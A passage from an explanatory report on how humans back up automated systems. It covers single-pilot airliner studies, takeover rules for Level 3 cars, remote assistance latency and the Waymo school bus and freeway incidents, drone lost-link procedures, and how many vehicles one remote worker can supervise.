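| A fellow pilot notices subtle incapacitation, in a 1971 simulation | 30 seconds to 4 minutes, 90 seconds on average |
| A flight attendant notices it, with checks every 15 minutes | Up to 15 minutes, if at all |
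| A woken pilot recovers from sleep inertia, the grogginess after sleep | Up to 35 minutes |

If the cabin loses pressure, the sleeping pilot has about 15 seconds to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask. Rutten and colleagues found it unclear whether that is feasible. In less urgent emergencies, the woken pilot is meant to wait until her head clears before she takes control or helps with decisions. Most participants in the experiment found this hard to obey, and some thought it quite unrealistic for a captain. Their reaction is understandable, since waiting could mean sitting idle for half an hour while a colleague deals with a fire.

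Total incapacitation is rare. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites a rate of 0.45 in-flight medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. But surveyed pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 hours, some 44,000 times as often. The survey did not define "subtle", and the answers probably include many cases of ordinary tiredness. Tiredness is still serious when the other pilot is asleep. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot stretch, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off.

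The companion report also gives American accident data from the 1980s. Scheduled airlines recorded 51 cases of an incapacitated pilot, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. Charter and similar flights recorded 32 cases, with 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Those small aircraft lacked the automation of a modern airliner and had no second pilot asleep in the back, so the comparison exaggerates the danger of the new proposal. It still gives a good idea of how much a second pilot improves safety when nothing else takes over.

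A lone pilot also has nobody to check her decisions. In the A350 experiment, one pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Workload was comfortable in quiet cruise but could become high after a complicated failure. It varied a lot between crews, and pilots who called their colleague back early had an easier time than those who waited.

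Not every result went against the idea. Crews handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted rest as otherwise, but the experiment was small, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The researchers also raised the more basic difficulty that the lone pilot can't leave her seat for 150 minutes, while healthy pilots need the toilet on average a little more than every two hours.

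Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying the arrangement is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to detect a sick pilot or support a lone one, so nobody could test them. The conclusion is hard to dispute, because the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to remove a safeguard.

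### Two readings of the same study

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) called the result a "clear validation" of its concerns, though "not a final verdict", in a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. In August 2025 it put its case to ICAO's assembly with the international federations of transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA). Their *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* argues that two pilots side by side notice each other's errors through constant talk and unspoken cues, and that young pilots learn the job by flying with experienced ones for the whole flight.

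Pilots' unions have jobs at stake, but the researchers agree with them about cross-checking. The unions go further than the evidence when they call the risks "beyond tolerable levels". The study found that nobody has shown the risks to be acceptable, and better equipment might change that.

The industry's case depends on that equipment. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus says new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better during the cruise. Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* reports that airlines hope to ease a pilot shortage. Early proposals barred pilots with medical conditions or too little experience from flying alone. Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) quotes a source familiar with the Airbus project as saying the A350 would get extra automatic protection against fire and engine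 failure, and an autopilot that keeps working in more circumstances than today's. If the aircraft can fly safely without a pilot's help for 35 minutes after almost any failure, the sleeping pilot's slow recovery matters much less.

EASA has left that route open. Gilbert, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, notes that the agency used current cockpits as its reference and now wants to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness and reduces their workload. Airlines would first use the new systems on normal two-pilot flights. This order is sensible because a detector that misses a drowsy pilot does little harm when a second pilot is present, and each miss provides data. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that the agency doesn't expect a decision on new rules until the end of the decade.

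### Ten seconds to take over a car

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Their maximum speed was 60 km/h when the regulation took effect in 2021 and has been 130 km/h since 2023. While the system is on, the driver is a fallback user. The regulation's introduction, as reproduced by MarkLines, makes the system responsible for "all situations including failures". When the driver has to take back control, the car issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation) and must at the same moment turn off whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens.

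The car keeps driving while the driver gets ready to take over. Within four seconds of the request, it must strengthen the warning with something she can feel as well as see or hear. If she still hasn't taken over, the car brings itself to a stop, but it normally has to wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins. After a severe failure, it may begin at once. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the usual limit for this manoeuvre, takes about nine more seconds and another 163 metres.

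These ten seconds differ from Boeing's four because a car approved under Regulation 157 has to cope with a driver who never responds, whereas nothing else corrected the stabiliser if a MAX pilot was slow. Stopping in a motorway lane is not safe, but it is much better than carrying on with nobody in control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's mandatory standard of July 2026 also requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes as it brings itself to a safe stop if the user fails to take over.

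Most people respond in much less than ten seconds. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet, and faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. The effect of practice suggests that real drivers, who might receive a takeover request once in several months, will be slower than the average participant.

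The average also doesn't show how slow the slowest people are, and they matter most for safety. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton report that 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to do so with nothing wrong. A car therefore can't treat ten seconds without a response as proof that the driver is asleep. The longest times don't show that anyone needed 25 seconds, since the drivers were under no pressure and could take as long as they liked.

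Taking hold of the wheel is only the first step in regaining control. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues compared takeover requests given five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers with less time acted sooner but worse, for instance checking their mirrors less. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control for their steering to stabilise. A later meta-analysis by Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that drivers also took over less well when they had been busy with tasks that, like driving, require the eyes and hands.

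Nearly all of this work took place in simulators, where drivers face no physical danger. Real danger might make them respond faster, or it might make them panic. Regulation 157 best handles the driver who ignores a takeover request. A driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds, before she understands the reason for the request, is a harder problem because the system may treat her action as a successful takeover and switch itself off.

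### Handing back control only to someone who is ready

To address this problem, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the safety group ETSC, proposed amendments in October 2026 to UN Regulation 185, the new rules for complete automated driving systems, and to the matching global regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the main proposal would allow a system that relies on a fallback user to begin handing back control only if it can assess her as available to drive. The sponsors worry that the present wording could oblige a system to start the handover whenever the user asks, even if she is in no state to drive.

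Under further proposals, the system would reduce its control gradually in the seconds that follow, as the driver takes over, and could increase it again if the car became unsafe. If she still wasn't suitably engaged when the time ran out, the system would have to cancel the handover, tell her why and bring the car to a minimal risk condition. If she had asked for the handover, it could carry on driving instead. An early notice to get ready would not start the countdown, so a driver who needs half a minute to put away a laptop could have it, provided the car can foresee the end of its route or operating area.

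The sponsors would also redefine "suitably engaged". The test currently includes contact with the steering wheel and a gaze in one direction. Under the proposal, the driver would have to be in a position to operate the controls, but could look at any area relevant to driving, such as the mirrors. She would also need to have responded appropriately to the transfer. This last condition is the most useful because it relies on what she does as well as where she is looking, and steering smoothly round a bend, for example, shows at least that she can see it.

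The proposals create a problem when the driver and the car disagree. Suppose a driver sees a lorry shedding its load and swerves, and the car, which hasn't detected the load, classifies her steering as unsafe and steers back. The sponsors want the system to respond to her request to deactivate it, but they would also let it retake control if it classifies her driving as unsafe. The wording will have to specify whether the driver or the system prevails, which also affects how far she can fairly be held responsible for the result.

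The proposals went before the working group in Sydney from 6 to 9 October and are not yet part of any regulation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group's new mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments. Regulation 185 has not yet entered into force, so the first systems approved under it may well hand over control according to its current wording.

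## Whether a remote person can know enough and act in time

A remote driver or assistant knows only what the car's sensors send her, and that information is already slightly old when it arrives. A fallback user who takes over from inside the car has felt it brake, heard the rain and perhaps noticed the traffic getting heavier. How much these limits matter depends mostly on whether the remote person is driving the car or answering a question about it.

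### What a screen leaves out

Drivers rely on what they feel and hear more than they realise. On an icy bend, they can feel the steering go light and the car begin to slide before the road ahead looks any different. Tener and Lanir (2025) point out in *Guiding, not Driving* that a remote driver can't feel the forces on the vehicle or the slope of the road, and often can't hear its surroundings. A driver in the car can hear a siren behind a building, but a remote driver without sound can't detect the ambulance until it comes round the corner into the camera's view.

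Video also makes speed and distance harder to judge. An ordinary screen gives both eyes the same flat picture, and if the remote driver moves her head, near objects don't shift against far ones as they would in the car. People judge their speed partly by how fast things stream past at the edges of their vision, which a narrow camera view cuts off. Germany requires a wide view and outside sound for remote driving, which replace some of the missing cues, but they don't let the driver feel the car skid.

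A remote worker who answers a call for help also usually joins without knowing what led up to the problem, as Tener and Lanir note. Someone in the car may remember that a police car went past two streets ago, or that a sign warned of a school. Tener and Lanir's prototype screen therefore shows the speed limit, earlier road signs and warnings of what lies ahead. This is an easy way to restore some of the context, though the designer has to guess which facts will matter.

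A remote person has some advantages as well. Zoox's staff can see what the automated system has detected and planned, which a passenger could not tell by looking through the windscreen. A remote person is also in no danger and, if the car has stopped, has time to check again before answering.

### How quickly people understand a scene on video

Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for noticing what is around you, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how long people take to develop it in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated whether each was going faster or slower than their own car.

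Longer clips helped people locate the cars, but the benefit levelled off at around 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The study was about drivers who take back control of an automated car, but the participants sat at a monitor and saw each scene without knowing what had happened before it, much as a remote worker does. A remote worker who answers within five seconds may therefore know roughly where everything is without knowing how fast it is moving. That is enough to advise a car about a fallen branch, but not to choose a gap in moving traffic. Trained staff who know the streets may be quicker than volunteers in a laboratory.

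In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Clare Mutzenich and colleagues had ten people watch eight videos of driving and, when each one stopped, describe aloud what was happening and what might happen next. The participants moved back and forth between explaining the scene and predicting its outcome. The study is useful to people who design screens for remote operators, but it did not measure how often operators would make the wrong decision.

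### Designs for driving and for advising

Engineers have tried to reduce what the remote person needs to know by having the vehicle do more of the work. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) sorts the designs into six types.

| Design | What the remote person does | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Driving |
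| Shared control | Does the same, but the vehicle corrects unsafe commands | Driving |
| Trajectory guidance | Draws a path that the vehicle follows | Driving |
| Waypoint guidance | Marks points; the vehicle checks them and plans its own path | Advising |
| Collaborative planning | Chooses between paths that the vehicle suggests | Advising |
| Perception modification | Corrects the vehicle's model of its surroundings, for instance by removing an obstacle that isn't there | Advising |

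Brecht and colleagues count trajectory guidance as driving, but not waypoint guidance, because in trajectory guidance the person decides the path and the vehicle follows it. The two could look almost the same on a screen, since in both the person marks where the vehicle should go.

The experiments they review support giving the vehicle more to do, though with some drawbacks. Drivers had fewer collisions with shared control than with direct control. In a simulator study, trajectory guidance worked better with delay and on slippery roads, but people took longer to finish the task. Perception modification was less mentally demanding than direct control.

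All of these studies used direct control as the comparison, and Brecht and colleagues found none that compared the advisory designs with one another. They list ten evaluations of direct control but only one each of waypoint guidance and perception modification. It is reasonable to believe that advising a vehicle remotely is safer than driving it remotely, but this belief is based more on argument than on experiments.

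Tener and Lanir's own study doesn't fill this gap. They built a tablet interface with commands such as "bypass from left" and asked 14 experienced remote operators to try it on three problems: police blocking a road, a merge into heavy traffic, and an obstacle in the way. The prototype consisted of 175 linked screens, with pictures from a simulator. A test like this can establish whether experts find an interface acceptable and easy to use, but not how often they would give a real car a wrong answer.

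The design also assumes that a car that can't continue will usually identify the reason, so that the tablet can offer suitable commands. If the car misclassifies its situation, the tablet may offer the wrong commands, or the car may never contact anyone.

### How late the picture is

In its 2026 inquiry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how long their signals take to travel. Most that answered gave a figure for only one direction.

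| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

A dash means that Markey's office published no figure. The missing figure for Tesla matters most, because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its cars. Tesla did tell Markey in its letter that the system checks the connection quality before accepting direct control.

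Waymo and Markey disagree about whether the overseas figure shows that distance matters. Waymo argues that the route a signal takes through the network matters far more than distance, since its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office replies that staff abroad have a delay two-thirds longer. Both have a point, because distance adds much less delay within the United States than across the Pacific. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes at least 55 milliseconds to cover the 11,000 km or so from San Francisco to Manila. That accounts for over half of the extra 100 milliseconds, and better equipment along the route cannot remove it.

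The most commonly quoted limit on delay in remote driving is 300 milliseconds. Markey's office takes it from *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters* (2019), a simulator experiment by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. Twenty-eight people drove several scenarios with different delays, and a delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make them drive worse. A variable delay did not consistently make their driving worse.

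This is decent evidence that 300 milliseconds is too slow for normal remote driving, but it doesn't show that anything shorter is safe. Germany's limit is stricter, at 200 milliseconds for the round trip. The companies report one-way figures, which need to be doubled for comparison. Waymo's 150 milliseconds becomes about 300, and its 250 becomes 500. Even May Mobility would only just meet the German limit at its fastest. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance.

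### Twenty-one metres

Suppose a remote driver is controlling a car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a child steps into the road. The picture takes 250 milliseconds to reach the driver. The driver needs one second to react, and the command to brake takes another 250 milliseconds to reach the car. The car travels for 1.5 seconds, or about 21 metres, before it begins to brake.

A driver in the car who also needed one second to react would travel about 14 metres before braking. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², either car needs another 14 metres or so to stop. If the child is 28 metres away, the driver in the car stops just in time, while the remotely driven car, delayed by a further half a second, hits the child at about 35 km/h, fast enough to cause serious injury.

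A remote driver can't react faster to make up for the network delay, so she has to drive more slowly or rely on the car's own emergency braking. Tesla's limit of 10 mph helps a great deal, because at that speed, with the same delays, the car would travel less than 7 metres before braking and need only about 1.5 metres more to stop.

### Advice to a car that has stopped

Motional writes that its cars usually request help when they are stopped or moving very slowly. A half-second delay that could injure a child during remote driving then usually just makes a passenger wait longer, because the car covers little or no distance in that time.

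The network accounts for little of the wait. According to Waymo, the average time between a request and an answer is "a matter of seconds", including the time the worker takes to look and decide. If that were five seconds, moving the job from Michigan to Manila would add only 0.2 seconds, or 4%. Markey's office worries that May Mobility's worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds may be too slow for useful guidance in a dangerous situation. That delay would be a serious problem if the vehicle relied on the worker to avoid a collision, but May Mobility's vehicles give the worker no way to do so.

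Delay can still make advice wrong when the situation changes quickly. A police officer may wave a car forward and then raise a hand to stop it while the remote worker is deciding. If the car asked for help because it couldn't interpret the officer's gestures, it may not detect that the answer is now wrong. The risk of an outdated answer rises slightly with an extra half-second of delay, and much more if the worker takes ten seconds to answer.

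A shortage of available workers can cause far longer delays. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights but sent so many requests for confirmation that the answers came late, and a faster connection would have made little difference. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the company's admission that these delays added to the congestion.

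Remote help sometimes doesn't solve the problem soon enough. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that when a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer got into the car and drove it out of the way.

When an emergency lasts only a second or two, a remote assistant can help only after it is over. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from between two cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. An empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. These actions were useful but didn't require a fast connection.

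### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented case of bad remote advice took place in Austin eleven days earlier. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. The bus was in the right-hand westbound lane, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for such a bus.

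An empty Waymo travelling east was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. While it waited, three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the right-hand eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

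Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information, and whether the agent held an American driving licence. Nothing published so far suggests that either problem caused the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's typical delay for its American staff is 150 milliseconds. Even a half-second delay would have made no difference, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. The concern about foreign licences applies to Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

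The agent's answer was wrong, either because the agent misjudged a clear picture or because the picture was poor. The NTSB hasn't described what the agent could see or how long the answer took. A still picture might catch a flashing light between flashes, though this wouldn't explain why the agent missed the stop arms. The other cars driving past may have made it look as if the bus wasn't loading. The question also combined two things, so the car couldn't distinguish a "No" meaning that the vehicle wasn't a school bus from a "No" meaning that its signals were off.

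The companies say their systems reject dangerous advice, but here the advice removed the car's reason for waiting. A wrong "Yes" would have held up an empty car for perhaps a minute, while a wrong "No" sent it past a bus that was picking up children. Waymo could therefore require a second agent to confirm a "No" in such cases. This would help less if both agents looked at the same bad picture, so it would be better still if the car sent a new one, taken by another camera or a few seconds later.

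Waymo's earlier trouble with school buses came from a software fault instead. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that its software sometimes concluded that a waiting Waymo car was blocking the bus, and drove the car on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with this fault and finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, about two months before the Austin case. A software update could correct the fault in every car, but it can't stop a person from misreading a picture.

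Remote staff may have played a part in other cases too. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations came after it. The agency wants to find out what caused the violations. Waymo says it has improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March.

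The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January case and had apparently published no further findings by early December. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest. If the report includes the picture the agent saw and how long the agent took to answer, it will show whether the remedy should be better training, a better picture or a different question.

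### Cars that don't know they need help

A remote assistant who responds only to requests can't correct an error the car's software doesn't detect, because the car won't send a request. This is the most likely reason remote staff hardly appear in accounts of the incidents that got Waymo banned from California's freeways in November 2026.

On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo points out that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions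 or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

The department acted because an earlier remedy had failed. On two days in April, six Waymos had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May incidents to its driving system, which failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

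Waymo updated the software in June and also made changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a freeway construction zone. This is the only mention of remote staff in Waymo's account of the spring incidents, and it concerns what they can do once the car is in the wrong place. No public account describes an agent advising a car to enter a closed lane, in the spring or in November, and it is unclear from the accounts whether any of the cars requested help.

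Even if a car requested help on a freeway, the request might come too late. At 65 mph a car covers 145 metres in five seconds, so it could be well inside a closure before an agent replied. Agents could help more if they watched for cars behaving oddly, but Waymo's agents don't monitor the fleet, and monitoring it would require many more people. A cheaper improvement is to tell the cars about planned roadworks before they set off, as Waymo says it has begun to do.

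Waymo still has no complete remedy. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it was still working on a solution. The recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's DMV is asking for a better driving system rather than more remote staff. Its freeway ban will stay until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

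### When an aircraft loses its link

A command and control link through a satellite has a delay that no equipment can remove. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km above the equator, so a command sent through one travels at least 72,000 km, which takes 0.24 seconds. The pilot sees the result at least 0.24 seconds after that. Air forces have therefore often used a crew near the runway to take off and land large drones over a direct radio link, and a distant crew to fly the rest of the mission by satellite.

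If the link fails altogether, the aircraft has to continue by itself. The details vary between aircraft, but the procedure usually works like this:

1. Before take-off, the remote pilot loads a route for the aircraft to follow if it loses contact.
2. When the signal stops, the aircraft carries on for a set time in case the interruption is brief. At 200 knots it covers about 3 km in 30 seconds.
3. It then begins the lost-link route. In the United States its transponder, the device that identifies it on radar, can send the code 7400 to tell air traffic controllers what has happened.
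4. The pilot contacts the controllers by telephone or another line, tells them where the aircraft will go next, and tries to restore the link, while they keep other traffic clear.
5. If contact doesn't return, the aircraft follows the last part of its plan, such as landing at a chosen airport or circling over empty country.

Controllers already have a similar procedure for airliners whose radios fail, but an airliner still has pilots on board who can see a thunderstorm and fly around it. A remotely piloted aircraft that has lost its link can only follow its plan and use whatever equipment it carries to avoid other traffic. The remote pilot may know that the plan has become dangerous but have no way to change it.

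She is still responsible for the plan she approved, including the fuel to complete it and any updates it needs while the link works. She is also responsible for giving the controllers prompt, accurate information. Suppose her lost-link route ends at an airport that closes because of flooding. If she hears about the closure an hour before the link fails and doesn't update the route, she is responsible for sending the aircraft there. If the airport closes ten minutes after the link fails, she isn't responsible for that, but she still has to warn the controllers and the airport.

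The plan may also fail even if the pilot does nothing wrong. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning to its base as it should have, and it flew into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The people who wrote and tested the software are responsible for a fault like that.

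In April 2006, a Predator B, a large drone on border patrol, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its remote pilot triggered the lost-link procedure without understanding why the aircraft was losing height. The pilot's control console had frozen, so the pilot switched to the one beside it. A lever on the second console was in a position that cut off the fuel, which stopped the engine. The pilot hadn't used the checklist that would have caught this. Seeing the aircraft lose height, the pilot deliberately shut down the link so that the aircraft would climb and follow its preset route, but it couldn't climb without a working engine. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

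A pilot on board would almost certainly have heard and felt the engine stop. The NTSB blamed the failure to use the checklist, but it also criticised the operator's supervision. The consoles had also frozen repeatedly before. The pilot can fairly be held responsible for skipping the checklist. It is harder to blame the pilot for cutting the link, because that was a reasonable response to the information on the screen.

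## How many vehicles one person can answer for

A remote worker who supervises a single vehicle costs about as much as a driver, so remote supervision saves labour only if each person covers several vehicles. But the more vehicles she covers, the less she can know about any one of them. The number of vehicles per person is therefore a useful test of whether she can answer for what they do, as long as it is clear what she does for each.

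### Watching and answering calls

Someone who watches several vehicles has to notice trouble for herself, so she must constantly divide her attention among all of them. In a 1988 study by Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm, people could track about four or five marked shapes moving among identical ones. A vehicle in traffic is much harder to follow than a shape on a blank screen, so a person can probably watch only a few vehicles carefully.

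A person who answers calls from vehicles attends to each vehicle only during its calls. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle the "fan-out". In its simplest form, it is the average time from one call to the next from the same vehicle, divided by the time each call takes. If each car calls once an hour and each call takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 3,600 divided by 30, or 120 cars. This is an upper limit, because handling 120 cars would leave the person no spare time and would require that no two calls overlap.

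Sharing calls among many workers brings the number of cars each can handle closer to that limit. Suppose each worker had her own 43 cars, each calling once an hour for 30 seconds. More than a third of calls would come while she was busy with another car. If 70 workers instead share the calls from 3,000 cars, 25 are busy on average and somebody is almost always free.

The drawback is that no worker is then in charge of any particular car. Three workers might each answer a question during one trip without knowing about each other. Each can be held responsible for her own reply, but not for the whole trip or for a mistake the car makes without requesting help. A high ratio of cars to workers is therefore compatible with real responsibility only if that responsibility is narrow.

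A remote operator's work can also change from answering a vehicle's requests for help to monitoring it. Wolf and colleagues cite research in favor of helping only on request, but they would require the operator to monitor any vehicle that leaves the conditions it was designed for. During that time, she is responsible for only that vehicle.

### What companies have disclosed

In a letter of 17 February 2026, Waymo told Senator Markey that it had over 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. The ratio on the road is lower, because some cars are always charging or parked. It may also have changed, since Waymo's recall in November covered 4,488 vehicles and the company has published no newer staff figure. Not all 70 assistants can answer every request, because the system sends each request to someone certified for that type.

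Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors closed in 2024, was more open. In November 2023 it told CNBC that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars were receiving remote help 2% to 4% of the time. These figures suggest that each assistant was busy for between 30% and 80% of a shift. A fleet with many cars per assistant can still need a lot of labour. Cruise also needed many people in other jobs, and The New York Times had reported that it had about 1.5 operations workers per car.

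| Company | Date of figure | Vehicles per person | The person's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | February 2026 | About 43, calculated from totals | Answers requests |
| Cruise | November 2023 | 15–20 | Answered requests |
| Pony.ai (China) | 2025 | About 20, with 30 planned | Answers requests |
| Baidu Apollo Go (China) | 2024 | About 3 | Monitors, and can drive remotely |
| Wisk (United States) | 2022 plan | Up to 3 | Supervises whole flights |

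Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-seat air taxi with no pilot on board. Under its plan, a "multi-vehicle supervisor" on the ground would monitor up to three aircraft and could order a change such as a different landing site, but would have no stick to fly them with. It makes sense that this limit is much lower than Waymo's 43, because a car that needs help can wait at the kerb while the assistant finishes with another, whereas an aircraft with a problem keeps flying and using up its battery.

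Small delivery drones fall in between, because they carry no people and can usually turn back or land by themselves. Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, has let one pilot oversee more than a dozen drones at once.

Ratios also leave out how long people work. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Handling twenty vehicles would be harder in the eleventh hour of a night shift than in the first.

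### What happens as the number rises

The best-known experiment on how many vehicles one person can supervise is reported in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that flew themselves. The participants had to redirect the missiles to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with research on air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

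The missile study's limit of 16 missiles doesn't apply to taxis, but its finding about workload might. Performance fell significantly once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. A regulator could apply that threshold to any remote centre by measuring how much of each shift the staff spend on calls. Cruise's assistants would have exceeded it at the upper end of the range.

Too little work also causes trouble, so giving someone fewer vehicles to watch will not necessarily make her watch them better. In a 2013 experiment by Cummings and colleagues, people supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours and had to do something only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of it, so some people can evidently stop paying attention and still respond in time. A remote worker can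 do that safely if her screen alerts her to each request, but not if she must notice problems herself.

### A queue with invented numbers

The companies withheld their request rates from Markey, so nobody outside them can calculate how close their staff are to the limit. As an illustration, Waymo's published totals are 3,000 vehicles and 70 staff. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 140 a minute.

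| Requests per vehicle per hour | Requests per minute | Staff busy, or needed, on average | Result with 70 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | Almost no waiting |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | Little waiting, but staff are busy 71% of the time |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | The backlog grows by about 60 requests a minute |

At two requests an hour, the cars would still get prompt answers, but the staff would have reached the workload at which Cummings and Guerlain's participants began to perform worse. The answers could therefore get worse before any queue formed.

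If each car sent four questions per hour of driving, the queue would grow quickly and then level off at about 900 stuck cars, or 30% of the fleet, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new questions. Each car would wait more than six minutes for an answer, drive for an average of 15 minutes, and get stuck again.

Average load is a poor guide to the danger of too many cars needing help at once. Waymo forecasts its staffing needs by city, time of day and expected mileage. This should work well while cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a funeral procession, because the total across thousands of cars is fairly steady. But if the traffic lights fail across a city, hundreds of cars need the same help at the same time. Keeping 100 people on duty for such an evening would leave 75 of them idle on an ordinary one, so a company has a strong reason not to.

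Reducing the number of cars that call for help is cheaper than adding remote staff. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more people or moves calls to another centre. This is sensible, but it only works if the company acts before the cars are stuck.

### The San Francisco power cut

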